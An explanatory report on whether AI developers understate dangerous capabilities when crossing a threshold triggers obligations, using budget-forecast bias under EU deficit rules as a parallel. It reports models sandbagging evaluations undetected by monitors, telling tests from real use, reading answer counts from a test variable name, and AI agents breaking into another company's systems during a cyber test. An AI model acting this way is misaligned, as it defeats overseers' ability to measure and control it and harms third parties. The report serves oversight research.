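# Do AI developers underestimate dangerous capabilities when thresholds trigger obligations?

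## What is a capability threshold, and who decides whether a model has crossed it?

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which an AI model's developer must take further steps, such as adding safeguards, delaying a release or stopping development. A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Developers set their thresholds in published policies, also called safety frameworks. METR, a research group that introduced the idea in 2023, surveys these policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies, nine of which have capability thresholds.

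Under these frameworks, the developer generally tests the model and judges whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the same developer bears the resulting burden. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the top cybersecurity threshold in its framework, and it began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework of rival developer Anthropic, has written that its binding thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that Karnofsky does not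 believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

A judgement of this kind is a self-assessment when the developer making it would also bear the obligation. Self-assessment may lead to underestimation, where developers report, intentionally or not, less capability than a well-resourced independent test would find.

### From a threat to a score

A test starts from a threat model, an account of who might do severe harm with an AI model's help and what currently stops them. One threat in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators look for tasks that stand in for the difficult parts. Laboratory work depends on hands-on knowledge that publications leave out, and OpenAI built a test called TroubleshootingBench to measure it. According to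 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, scientists with PhDs in relevant fields wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. For each protocol they wrote three questions in which an experiment has gone wrong and the model must find the mistake. Because the material is not online, the model cannot recite an answer from its training data.

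The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most a model can do, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI commits to testing with the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If the company plans to release the model's weights (its numerical parameters), testers should also do some further training, since anyone could do so after release. These choices affect the results a good deal. Astra, for example, scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, and 63.46% after an adjustment for the questions it refused.

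To judge the score, OpenAI compared it with the results of twelve PhD experts who answered the same questions. It took the 80th-percentile expert's result, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold", meaning a score above which the model may have reached the capability threshold. Astra exceeded it on either figure. No such human baseline exists for more advanced capabilities. To look for the highest level of biological capability, OpenAI has the model predict the results of experiments, most of them unpublished, such as how well mutated versions of a human protein work or how readily certain bat coronaviruses enter cells. Astra scored below OpenAI's cutoff on all four of the current tests. On the protein test it scored 0.40 against a cutoff of 0.60, though the same score would have been a warning if OpenAI had set the cutoff at 0.35. On cell entry it scored 0.45 at best against a cutoff of 0.75.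 OpenAI set both cutoffs after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them is difficult.

The last step is judgement, because no test score directly establishes whether a model could help novices make weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, calls the decision "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence on how sound the tests were. If automated tests leave doubt, the company can commission slower work, such as expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies or an outside evaluation.

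A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Completing a task usually shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the testers didn't elicit it. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Concluding that a model has not reached a threshold, or "ruling out", therefore requires evidence that the tasks were no harder than the threat requires, that the tools were adequate, and that the model tried to complete the tasks.

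Evaluators now also have to ask whether a model tried its best in a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to evade the monitors, so the result is evidence that Astra can underperform undetected, but it does not show that Astra did so in its capability tests.

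A low score can be hard to interpret, as one test that OpenAI has since retired shows. The model received five candidate proteins and had to pick out those that bind to a target. Exactly one in each set did. The threshold was 30%. Astra scored 0.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Choosing one protein at random would succeed about 20% of the time, so unless the scoring corrects for chance, a zero probably has more to do with how the model approached the task than with its understanding of biology. The test could also produce inflated scores, because some intermediate versions of the model worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test environment.

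High scores also need checking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that one instead. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the score, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

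### From a score to a duty

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent.

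| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
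| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| What OpenAI must do | Apply strict security controls; in biology and cybersecurity, add safeguards against misuse before external release; in cybersecurity, also add safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use | Have safeguards in place during development, and halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough |

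A High rating mostly delays a launch, while a Critical rating interferes with research. Astra is the only model that OpenAI has publicly rated Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model had. In between, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and held back its largest training run until 28 August, though it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. A separate incident also contributed to the disruption. AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in response.

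At OpenAI, three bodies take part in the decision, all inside the company that would face the obligations if a model were found to have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the test results, determines whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. It can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and it appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the full board, which has authority over the chief executive, can reverse them. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it deems that a release warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible".

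Parts of this structure are changing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, which dates from April 2025.

Other developers use similar designs under different names. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR excerpts, pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". A new version in February 2026 dropped the company's commitment to pause when it cannot meet those safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

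### What the law adds

Some legal duties depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, applies to models above 10^26 and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. These thresholds leave little room for opinion, because a developer can count operations before testing the model and an outsider can estimate them. But they determine only which models and companies the law covers, and are a poor guide to what a given model can do.

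Lawmakers have relied on capability levels that developers write themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, also define their own risk tiers, according to the text that METR reproduces. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Gallagher notes that New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish and follow a framework.

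California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, which would put both laws at risk.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections, regardless of how dangerous it thinks its model is. The duty to add safeguards comes from the framework and usually depends on a finding that the model has crossed a threshold. In OpenAI's legal compliance document, for example, the upper two of the three tiers for cyberattacks and for biological weapons repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word, and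 OpenAI decides by its own overall judgement which tier a model is in. A developer can break such a law by ignoring its framework, and there is already a dispute over whether OpenAI departed from its own. But a developer that sincerely and wrongly places its model below the threshold appears to have followed its framework. The California Legislature acknowledges in *California SB 53* (2025) that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

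### The fiscal parallel

Governments have long been in a similar position with fiscal rules, which are numerical limits on a government's deficit, debt or spending. The best-known is the EU's deficit limit of 3% of GDP. A finance ministry forecasts its government's deficit when it draws up a budget, and a forecast above the limit means spending cuts, tax rises or a dispute with the EU. A slightly more optimistic forecast for growth or tax revenue avoids all three for a while. But statisticians later publish the actual figure, so anyone can calculate the forecast error, which is the forecast budget balance minus the actual one. If a government forecasts a balance of −2.8% of GDP and the outcome is −3.6%, the error is +0.8 percentage points, where a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. Such errors have been recorded for decades of budgets. AI developers have no equivalent record,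 because no statistical office publishes a model's true capability a year after its release.

A forecaster can make large errors without being biased. Suppose one ministry's errors over four years are +2, −2, +1.5 and −1.5 points, and another's are +0.5 every year. The first ministry is less accurate every year, but its errors average zero. The second errs in the same direction every year, which is optimism bias. The average squared error equals the square of the average error (the bias) plus the variance of the errors around that average. Better data and methods can reduce the variance without changing the bias.

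Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do even when nobody has an incentive to get a low result, because testers who run out of time or lack the right tools will miss some of its capabilities. To show that obligations also contribute, one would need evidence that the underestimation grows when a high result would be bad for the developer, for example when a model is close to a threshold.

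Incentives can lower a published score even when nobody is dishonest. A developer could deliberately test with weak tools, but careful, honest staff could also investigate every alarming score for contamination and accept every reassuring one. They would then correct only the errors that made scores too high. In both cases the published score is too low, and outsiders cannot tell from the number alone whether the developer did this deliberately.

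## Do official budget forecasts turn optimistic when a deficit limit binds?

Testing whether a deficit limit distorts forecasts requires comparing governments that face the limit with similar governments that do not. The EU allows this comparison. Its 3% limit, part of the Stability and Growth Pact, applies to every member state, but the EU can fine only countries that use the euro. If the limit makes forecasts optimistic, euro governments with deficits above 3% should be more optimistic than other European governments with similar deficits.

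Frankel and Schreger (2013) made this comparison in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*. They collected official forecasts from 34 countries and kept the 24 with at least ten years of data, 17 of them European. Most of the countries they dropped were in Central and Eastern Europe and had only started publishing forecasts in 2005, so their records covered little except the financial crisis. For EU countries, the forecasts from 1999 onwards come from programmes that governments must send to the European Commission each year, covering at least the next three years. Most series run to 2011.

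### How large the average error is, and where it comes from

Official budget forecasts for the 17 European countries were too optimistic on average, by 0.52% of GDP one year ahead, 1.29% two years ahead and 2.4% three years ahead. For all 24 countries, the averages were 0.28%, 0.93% and 1.90%. A government that forecasts a deficit of 1% of GDP and is too optimistic by 2.4 points ends up with a deficit of 3.4%, which breaches a 3% limit.

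These averages give every country the same weight, and a few countries account for much of them. Frankel and Schreger (2012), in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, the working paper behind the article, list the average error for each country. Some of their figures, in points of GDP:

| Country | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
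| Greece | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Ireland | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Portugal | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Italy | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| France | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Germany | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Sweden | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Finland | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Luxembourg | −1.8 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| United States | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Canada | −0.9 | −0.5 | no data |

Without Greece, Ireland and Portugal, the European average is almost zero one year ahead, about 0.6 points two years ahead and about 1.6 points three years ahead. Optimism was therefore common in forecasts two and three years ahead but limited to particular countries in forecasts for the coming year.

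The average error depends as much on whether the financial crisis is included as on which countries are. For 2009, the average error was 3.9 points one year ahead and 6.2 points two years ahead. For 1999 to 2007, the yearly averages in the working paper are roughly zero at both horizons. Hardly any forecaster saw the crisis coming, so an average that includes it is weak evidence that governments skew their forecasts. Looking at which governments were optimistic, and when, is more useful.

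### The breaches that nobody forecast

The working paper also counts how often governments forecast a deficit above 3%, and how often they had one, in the pre-crisis years from 1999 to 2007.

| | Euro: forecasts | Euro: breaches forecast | Euro: actual breaches | Non-euro: forecasts | Non-euro: breaches forecast | Non-euro: actual breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 94 | 8 | 30 | 115 | 5 | 8 |
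| Two years ahead | 82 | 1 | 28 | 93 | 5 | 8 |
| Three years ahead | 70 | 0 | 24 | 53 | 2 | 10 |

Two years ahead, euro governments forecast one breach of the deficit limit and had 28, about a third of all outcomes. Governments outside the euro forecast five and had eight. They were no better at predicting which years would bring a breach, since none of the five they forecast happened and they missed all eight that did. But their forecast total was close to the actual total, whereas the euro governments' errors were almost all optimistic.

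Some of this gap would appear even with honest forecasts. A government that expects a deficit of 2.5% should forecast 2.5%, but bad luck will sometimes push the deficit above 3%. Unbiased forecasters will therefore usually predict fewer breaches than occur. This is unlikely to explain 28 breaches when only one was forecast, especially as countries that exceeded the limit often did so for several years running.

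The pattern is much weaker one year ahead, perhaps because a deficit only months away is harder to deny. Frankel and Schreger write that euro countries were less likely to forecast a breach at every horizon, but in their own counts, euro countries forecast a breach more often at one year, in 8 of 94 forecasts compared with 5 of 115 outside the euro.

### A worked example

Governments with large deficits generally expect those deficits to shrink faster than they actually do. Frankel and Schreger estimated that, for each point of deficit, European governments forecast a 0.289-point improvement in their budget balance over the next year, but the actual improvement was 0.0895 points.

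Take a government with a deficit of 5% of GDP:

- Forecast improvement: 0.289 × 5 = 1.45 points, which would bring the deficit down to about 3.6%.
- Actual improvement: 0.0895 × 5 = 0.45 points, which leaves it at about 4.6%.

The forecast is too optimistic by one percentage point. Over two years, the same calculation gives a forecast deficit of 2.7%, which is within the limit, and an actual deficit of 4.2%. However, the estimate of actual improvement over two years is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

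This example uses only the regression's deficit term, leaving out the constant and the output gap (how far the economy is above or below its trend), so it illustrates a tendency and would not predict a particular country's budget. When output is 1% further above trend, the budget forecast is about 0.6 points more optimistic one year ahead, 1.4 two years ahead and 1.9 three years ahead, because governments tend to assume that a boom will last.

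The estimates also pool countries inside and outside the euro. They show that governments with deficits are too optimistic, but not yet whether the deficit limit contributes to that optimism.

### What being over the limit adds

In their main regression, Frankel and Schreger grouped countries by whether they used the euro and whether their latest deficit exceeded 3% of GDP. They adjusted for the budget balance, the output gap and anything that affected all countries in a given year. They report that, among countries over 3%, forecasts from euro countries were more optimistic than those from non-euro countries by about 1.8 points of GDP one year ahead and about 2.2 points two years ahead. The two-year estimate is less certain, with a standard error of about one point.

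That description slightly overstates the gap. Outside the euro, countries over the 3% limit were only 0.03 points more optimistic at one year than those under it. Inside the euro, they were 1.80 points more optimistic. The 1.8 figure is the gap between these two differences. But euro countries *under* the limit were 0.6 points less optimistic than non-euro countries under it, although this estimate is not statistically significant. Including it, and assuming that output is at its trend, euro countries over 3% were more optimistic than non-euro countries over 3% by about 1.2 points at one year and 1.5 at two, which are still large errors for a budget.

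### Is the limit the cause?

Countries over the limit have large deficits by definition, so the apparent effect of the limit could really be an effect of large deficits. Adjusting for the budget balance solves this problem only if deficits affect forecasts in the same way inside and outside the euro. When Frankel and Schreger let the effect of deficits differ between the two groups, the effect of being over the limit falls from 1.8 to 0.2 points at one year. At two years it falls to 1.3 points. Neither effect is still statistically significant.

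At the one-year horizon, optimism rises steadily with the deficit, with no visible jump at 3%. Each additional point of deficit goes with about 0.31 points more optimism in euro countries and 0.04 points elsewhere.

A deficit limit could make forecasts optimistic in two ways. If governments only shave forecasts that are just over the limit, say from 3.2% to 2.9%, optimism should be concentrated among countries near 3%. But if governments over the limit have to show a path back below it, one with a deficit of 6% needs more optimism than one at 4%, so optimism should grow with the size of the breach. Frankel and Schreger also tested this second possibility. Each percentage point above 3% was associated with about 0.5 points more optimism in euro countries than in others in one-year forecasts, and 0.8 points more in two-year forecasts. After they controlled for how euro countries' forecasts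 respond to deficits in general, the one-year effect was no longer statistically significant, but the two-year effect remained, at about one point. The variables overlap so much that Frankel and Schreger put little weight on any of these estimates, and the data probably cannot separate the effect of the limit from that of the deficit with much confidence.

The crisis may also distort these estimates. One Irish forecast was 19.6 points too optimistic, in a period when the government was rescuing its banks, and a few errors of that size can move a regression with 243 observations. Adjusting for each year removes the crisis's average effect on all countries, but not the additional effect on some euro countries with large deficits, which were hit particularly hard. Frankel and Schreger's working paper reports results for 1999 to 2007 alone. In euro countries, each extra point of deficit goes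 with 0.38 points more optimism in both one-year and two-year forecasts. Elsewhere, the increase is less than 0.1 points and indistinguishable from zero. The link between deficits and optimism in the euro area therefore predates the crisis, but these results don't establish whether it had to do with the 3% limit. The comparison group also includes few large deficits, since only eight of the 115 one-year forecasts outside the euro before the crisis ended in a deficit above 3%.

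The study also relies on data that forecasters didn't have at the time. Its output gap comes from a statistical filter that uses later data, though the link between booms and optimism generally holds when recent growth replaces the output gap. Its budget figures are revised ones, so a finance minister who believed the current deficit was 2.8% may be counted as having known it was over the limit.

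Gilbert and de Jong (2014), in *Does the Stability and Growth Pact induce a bias in the EC's fiscal forecasts?*, come closer to a causal test. They point out that the 2013 regression shows governments with excessive deficits promising to reduce them too quickly, which does not directly prove that governments avoid forecasting a breach. Proving that requires knowing which governments *expected* to exceed 3%. The actual deficit is a poor guide to what they expected, because bad luck both pushes a country over the limit and makes its forecast look optimistic.

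To solve this, they predicted each breach from information available the year before: the country's current account, its output gap and its budget record over the previous four years. They used this prediction in place of the actual breach, and adjusted for bank rescues and surprises in economic growth. They studied the European Commission's own forecasts, published each spring for the current year, for 27 EU countries between 2001 and 2012. The Commission is not subject to the limit, but it depends heavily on what national officials tell it.

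For euro countries that had reason to expect a breach of the deficit limit, the Commission's forecasts were 1.3 to 1.4 points too optimistic. Outside the euro area, there was no significant effect. The euro-area bias appears both before and after 2008. It shrinks but remains when the most extreme errors are removed.

This is better evidence than the 2013 regression, but it has weaknesses. For the years before 2008, the estimate for non-euro countries is about as large as the one for euro countries, though less precise. When Gilbert and de Jong used still older information to predict breaches, the difference between the two groups was at best marginally significant. The method also assumes that a poor budget record affects forecast errors only through the channels they adjusted for. If countries with poor records also have worse budgets than forecast for other reasons, such as weak control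 over spending by ministries, the estimate would wrongly count some of that as an effect of the limit.

### Optimism without a limit, and caution with one

Governments can be optimistic without any threat of a fine. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011), an earlier study of 33 countries, found that official forecasts were too optimistic by an average of 0.2 points at one year, 0.8 at two and 1.5 at three. US and UK forecasts were among the optimistic ones at three years. In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. No fiscal rule required that forecast, but it helped the administration win support for tax cuts and new spending. The outlook soon became a deficit of about the same size.

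Frankel found that forecasts by euro countries were more optimistic than others, by about 0.9 points two years ahead. The difference was not significant one or three years ahead, and it largely disappeared once he allowed for euro governments' greater optimism during booms. This does not fit well with a simple explanation based on the deficit limit, since the limit should be easiest to meet in a boom. The later finding that optimism was concentrated among countries already over 3% fits that explanation better, but it comes from the regression whose weaknesses are described above.

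Other governments have erred towards caution. Studies that Frankel reviews, with data up to 2004, found that the United Kingdom, Sweden and Finland tended to overestimate their deficits. The United Kingdom and Sweden were not trying to join the euro, which suggests that the limit made the difference, but Finland had joined, and so had Luxembourg, whose forecasts were even more cautious. By 2011, however, British three-year forecasts were on average about as optimistic as Italian ones.

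Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004. Frankel, citing earlier work, attributes the overestimates to caution: the government had adopted a balanced-budget target and wanted to reduce the risk of missing it. So a fiscal rule can push forecasts in either direction, depending on whether a government suffers more for forecasting that it will break the rule or for actually breaking it.

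The years before countries joined the euro provide similar evidence. To be admitted, a government had to show that it met the deficit criterion. Frankel found that in the five years before entry, growth forecasts were optimistic but budget forecasts were not. He suggests that the prospect of exclusion led governments to meet the criterion, or at least to report that they had, since creative accounting was also an option. After entry, much of the scrutiny fell on plans, so a government could satisfy it with a favourable plan. This fits the idea that people distort whichever number has consequences, but these are only a few cases, and other things changed when countries adopted the euro.

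The time until the outcome is known also seems to matter. Pina and Venes (2007), in *The political economy of EDP fiscal forecasts*, studied forecasts that 15 EU governments reported early each year for that same year, between 1994 and 2006. On average, ten of the 15 did better than they had forecast. The bias was statistically significant in six countries, all of which were too pessimistic: Belgium, Spain, Ireland, Luxembourg, Finland and Sweden. All but Sweden had adopted the euro. Greece, Italy, France, Portugal and the United Kingdom were too optimistic on average, but by less than half a point each. A ministry forecasting the current year has more information and must explain any miss within months.

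After 2010 the EU tightened its fiscal rules and its checks on national forecasts, and the evidence since then is mixed. *Are Official Forecasts of Output Growth in the EU Still Biased?* (Cronin and McQuinn, 2020) found that official growth forecasts had become too pessimistic, but Cronin and McQuinn's 2023 article on official forecasts of government debt is subtitled "Undue optimism at a cost". *Institutional Quality and Official Budgetary Forecast Performance in EU Member States* (Cronin and McInerney, 2024) examined 24 countries from 2008 to 2019 and found that national budget frameworks counteract undue optimism, mostly where forecasts are most optimistic. None of these studies repeats the 2013 regression, so the best estimates of the limit's effect still come from data that end in 2011 or 2012.

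### Strategy or wishful thinking?

A finance minister who publishes a deficit forecast of 2.9% may be acting strategically, while expecting 3.5%, or may believe the lower number through wishful thinking. Other ministers do not mean the number as a prediction. EU rules require a government with an excessive deficit to plan its correction, so a programme that showed the deficit staying above 3% would amount to announcing that the government intended to break the rules. Frankel adds that some budget officials may set an ambitious target, knowing that spending will overrun, because they hope for a better result than a realistic target would produce.

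*Budgeting versus implementing fiscal policy in the EU*, a working paper by Beetsma, Giuliodori and Wierts later published as *Planning to cheat* (2009), compares budget plans with results in 14 EU countries between 1998 and 2007. It uses the figures available to governments at the time, so later revisions don't distort the comparison. Budget balances improved by 0.15 points less than planned in the first year of a plan, 0.35 points less in the second and 0.51 points less in the third. These shortfalls add up to about one point over three years, well below the 2.4 points that Frankel and Schreger report for a different group of countries and a period that includes the crisis.

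Most of the shortfall came from spending. Governments planned to reduce spending by 0.43% of GDP in the coming year and managed 0.13%. They also overestimated growth, by 0.19 percentage points in the first year and 0.61 in the third, but this explains less of the shortfall. Ministers have more control over spending than over growth, so these errors look more like broken promises than misjudgements about the economy.

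Beetsma and colleagues explain why such promises are attractive. A budget has to satisfy coalition partners, spending ministers, voters and the EU at once, and overestimated savings let them all agree. If the savings fail to appear, the government can blame bad luck. The published title implies that governments overestimate deliberately, but the same numbers could come from a finance minister who sincerely planned the cuts and was then overruled by the rest of the cabinet.

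Pina and Venes found that forecasts become more optimistic when an election is approaching, and Gilbert and de Jong estimate that the Commission's forecasts are 0.7 to 0.8 points more optimistic in election years. This pattern is hard to explain by honest misjudgements about the economy, but a government might also publish an honest forecast and then spend more than it had planned to win the election. Pina and Venes found that the effect was strongest when a government led by the former opposition reports the outcome, which could mean that the old government hid a deficit or that the new one was keen to find one.

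Sincere mistakes can look like an effect of the limit. When a government cuts spending or raises taxes, the economy usually shrinks, and economists call the size of this response the fiscal multiplier. *Fiscal policy and growth forecasts in the EU* (Cronin and McQuinn, 2021) cites a finding by Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh that forecasters underestimated multipliers in Europe during the recession of the early 2010s. Cuts therefore hurt growth more than expected, which would have kept deficits higher than forecast. Since the limit obliged countries with large deficits to make cuts, an honest forecaster using the standard assumptions of the time would have been too optimistic in just those countries. This cannot explain the pattern before 2008, but it may account for part of the large errors afterwards.

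The timing of optimism also doesn't settle whether it comes from wishful thinking or strategy. Frankel found that forecasts were too optimistic in slumps as well as in booms, and more so at longer horizons. He suggests that wishful thinking is strongest where uncertainty is greatest. But uncertainty also protects a strategic forecaster, who can publish a convenient number that no one can show was unreasonable.

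Determining whether officials knew their forecasts were wrong or believed them would require evidence of what they thought, such as internal forecasts that differ from the published ones. Gilbert and de Jong come closest among these studies by reconstructing what a government had reason to expect, but a minister can have every reason to expect a breach without admitting it even in private. The distinction still matters in practice, because the threat of exposure or a penalty may deter a minister who knows the forecast is wrong but does little to influence one who believes it. That minister would need to see a second forecast from someone with no stake in the result.

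## Do fiscal councils reduce the bias?

A fiscal council is a public body, independent of the government, that makes or checks budget forecasts. The Dutch one dates from 1945 and the US Congressional Budget Office from 1974, but two-thirds of the 39 councils counted at the end of 2016 had started work after 2007, according to *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Many of the new ones exist because EU law began to require them after the debt crisis.

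Some councils make their own forecasts, which the government may use or ignore. Others check the finance ministry's forecast, which in some countries needs their endorsement. Most also check whether the budget complies with the country's fiscal rules. France's High Council of Public Finance, for example, publishes an opinion on whether the government's growth forecast is realistic but does not make an official forecast itself. These opinions can be unfavourable. The EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026) reports a survey in which only 54% of the EU's councils rated their government's short-term inflation forecast plausible, a drop that the network links to the conflict in the Middle East.

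No fiscal council sets taxes or spending. An earlier IMF study, *The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils* (Debrun, Kinda and colleagues, 2013), contrasts councils with central banks, which set interest rates themselves. Budgets determine who pays and who benefits, and no government has handed control of its deficit to unelected experts. A council can therefore change a forecast only by influencing the people who make or use it.

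### How a body without power could change a forecast

Suppose a finance ministry forecasts a deficit of 2.9% of GDP and the fiscal council forecasts 3.6%. The minister has to explain the gap while parliament is still debating the budget, and can't say that nobody saw it coming if the deficit does reach 3.6%. Without the council's forecast, critics would have to wait for the outcome, and the minister could then blame bad luck. A minister who loses several such arguments also loses credibility, which makes the next optimistic forecast less useful to the minister.

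Beetsma and colleagues argue that voters who know the true state of the budget can more easily reward good policies and punish bad ones. This gives a strategic minister a reason to forecast honestly, but a minister whose optimism is sincere may dismiss the council's forecast as too gloomy.

A council should make more difference where few others publish comparable forecasts. Banks, research institutes and international organisations all forecast economic growth, so a ministry's growth forecast can already be checked against theirs. Few outsiders can forecast tax receipts and spending in the same detail. Debrun and colleagues report results that fit this. In countries whose councils assessed forecasts, had protected budgets or appeared often in the press, forecasts of the budget balance were on average unbiased or slightly cautious, while in other countries they were too optimistic. Growth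 forecasts were on average too optimistic in both groups.

However, a council can reduce forecast errors without the government forecasting more honestly. Debrun and colleagues raise the possibility that a government under scrutiny might keep the same forecast but stick more closely to its spending plans. That would be good for the public finances, but smaller errors would then not necessarily be evidence of less shading.

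There is some evidence that publicity matters. Debrun and colleagues counted press reports that mentioned each council alongside budget issues. Legally independent councils received more coverage, and countries whose councils received a lot of coverage had stronger budget balances. But newspapers may quote the council more in countries where the public already cares about deficits. Coverage was also only weakly related to whether the government was planning a large change in the budget.

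### Comparing countries with and without independent forecasts

The largest estimate of a council's effect comes from Frankel and Schreger, who used European Commission records to identify which of 15 EU countries had an independent body that forecast the budget balance. Among euro countries over the 3% limit, official forecasts in those with such a body were less optimistic by 2.7 points of GDP one year ahead and 2.8 points two years ahead. That is more than the extra optimism they attribute to being over the limit, so an independent forecast would appear to eliminate it.

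Each of these figures is the sum of four coefficients. Adding up the coefficients for the other groups of countries gives a less tidy picture. The table shows how much more optimistic (+) or less optimistic (−) official forecasts were where an independent body forecast the balance, in points of GDP:

| | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Euro countries over the 3% limit | −2.7 | −2.8 |
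| Euro countries under it | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Non-euro countries over it | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| Non-euro countries under it | +0.4 | +0.4 |

It is hard to see why an independent forecast would make a government 4.5 points *more* optimistic, and Frankel and Schreger say they cannot explain the large coefficient behind this figure. From 2001, the only countries in the sample outside the euro were Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom, so a few unusual forecasts may be responsible. The estimate for euro countries comes from the same regression, which is a reason to be cautious about its exact size.

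The headline figures also omit a term that makes the effect smaller as the deficit grows. For a euro country with a deficit of 5% and output at its trend, including that term reduces the difference to about 2.2 points at one year and 2.3 at two. The term is imprecise, but a country over the limit has a deficit of more than 3% by definition, so omitting it somewhat overstates the councils' effect.

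A more serious problem is that governments choose whether to create a council. Frankel and Schreger warn that countries which value honest forecasts may be both less inclined to distort them and more inclined to set up independent bodies. Councils would then be associated with honest forecasts even if they had no effect. The regression adjusts for the year but not for lasting differences between countries, so it can attribute other differences between the Netherlands and Greece to the council. This could matter because, according to the IMF's list of councils, Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands had them long before the financial crisis, while Greece, Ireland and Portugal, which had the largest average errors, only started theirs between 2010 and 2012.

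Countries with councils may also have other good institutions. In a separate regression, Frankel and Schreger found that national limits on the deficit were also associated with less optimism. For a euro country over the EU limit, moving from no national rule to one as strong as Britain's rule of 1997 to 2008 was associated with a reduction in optimism of about 3.7 points at the one-year horizon. Because they did not estimate the two effects together, a country with both a council and a strong national rule could make each look effective even if only one was.

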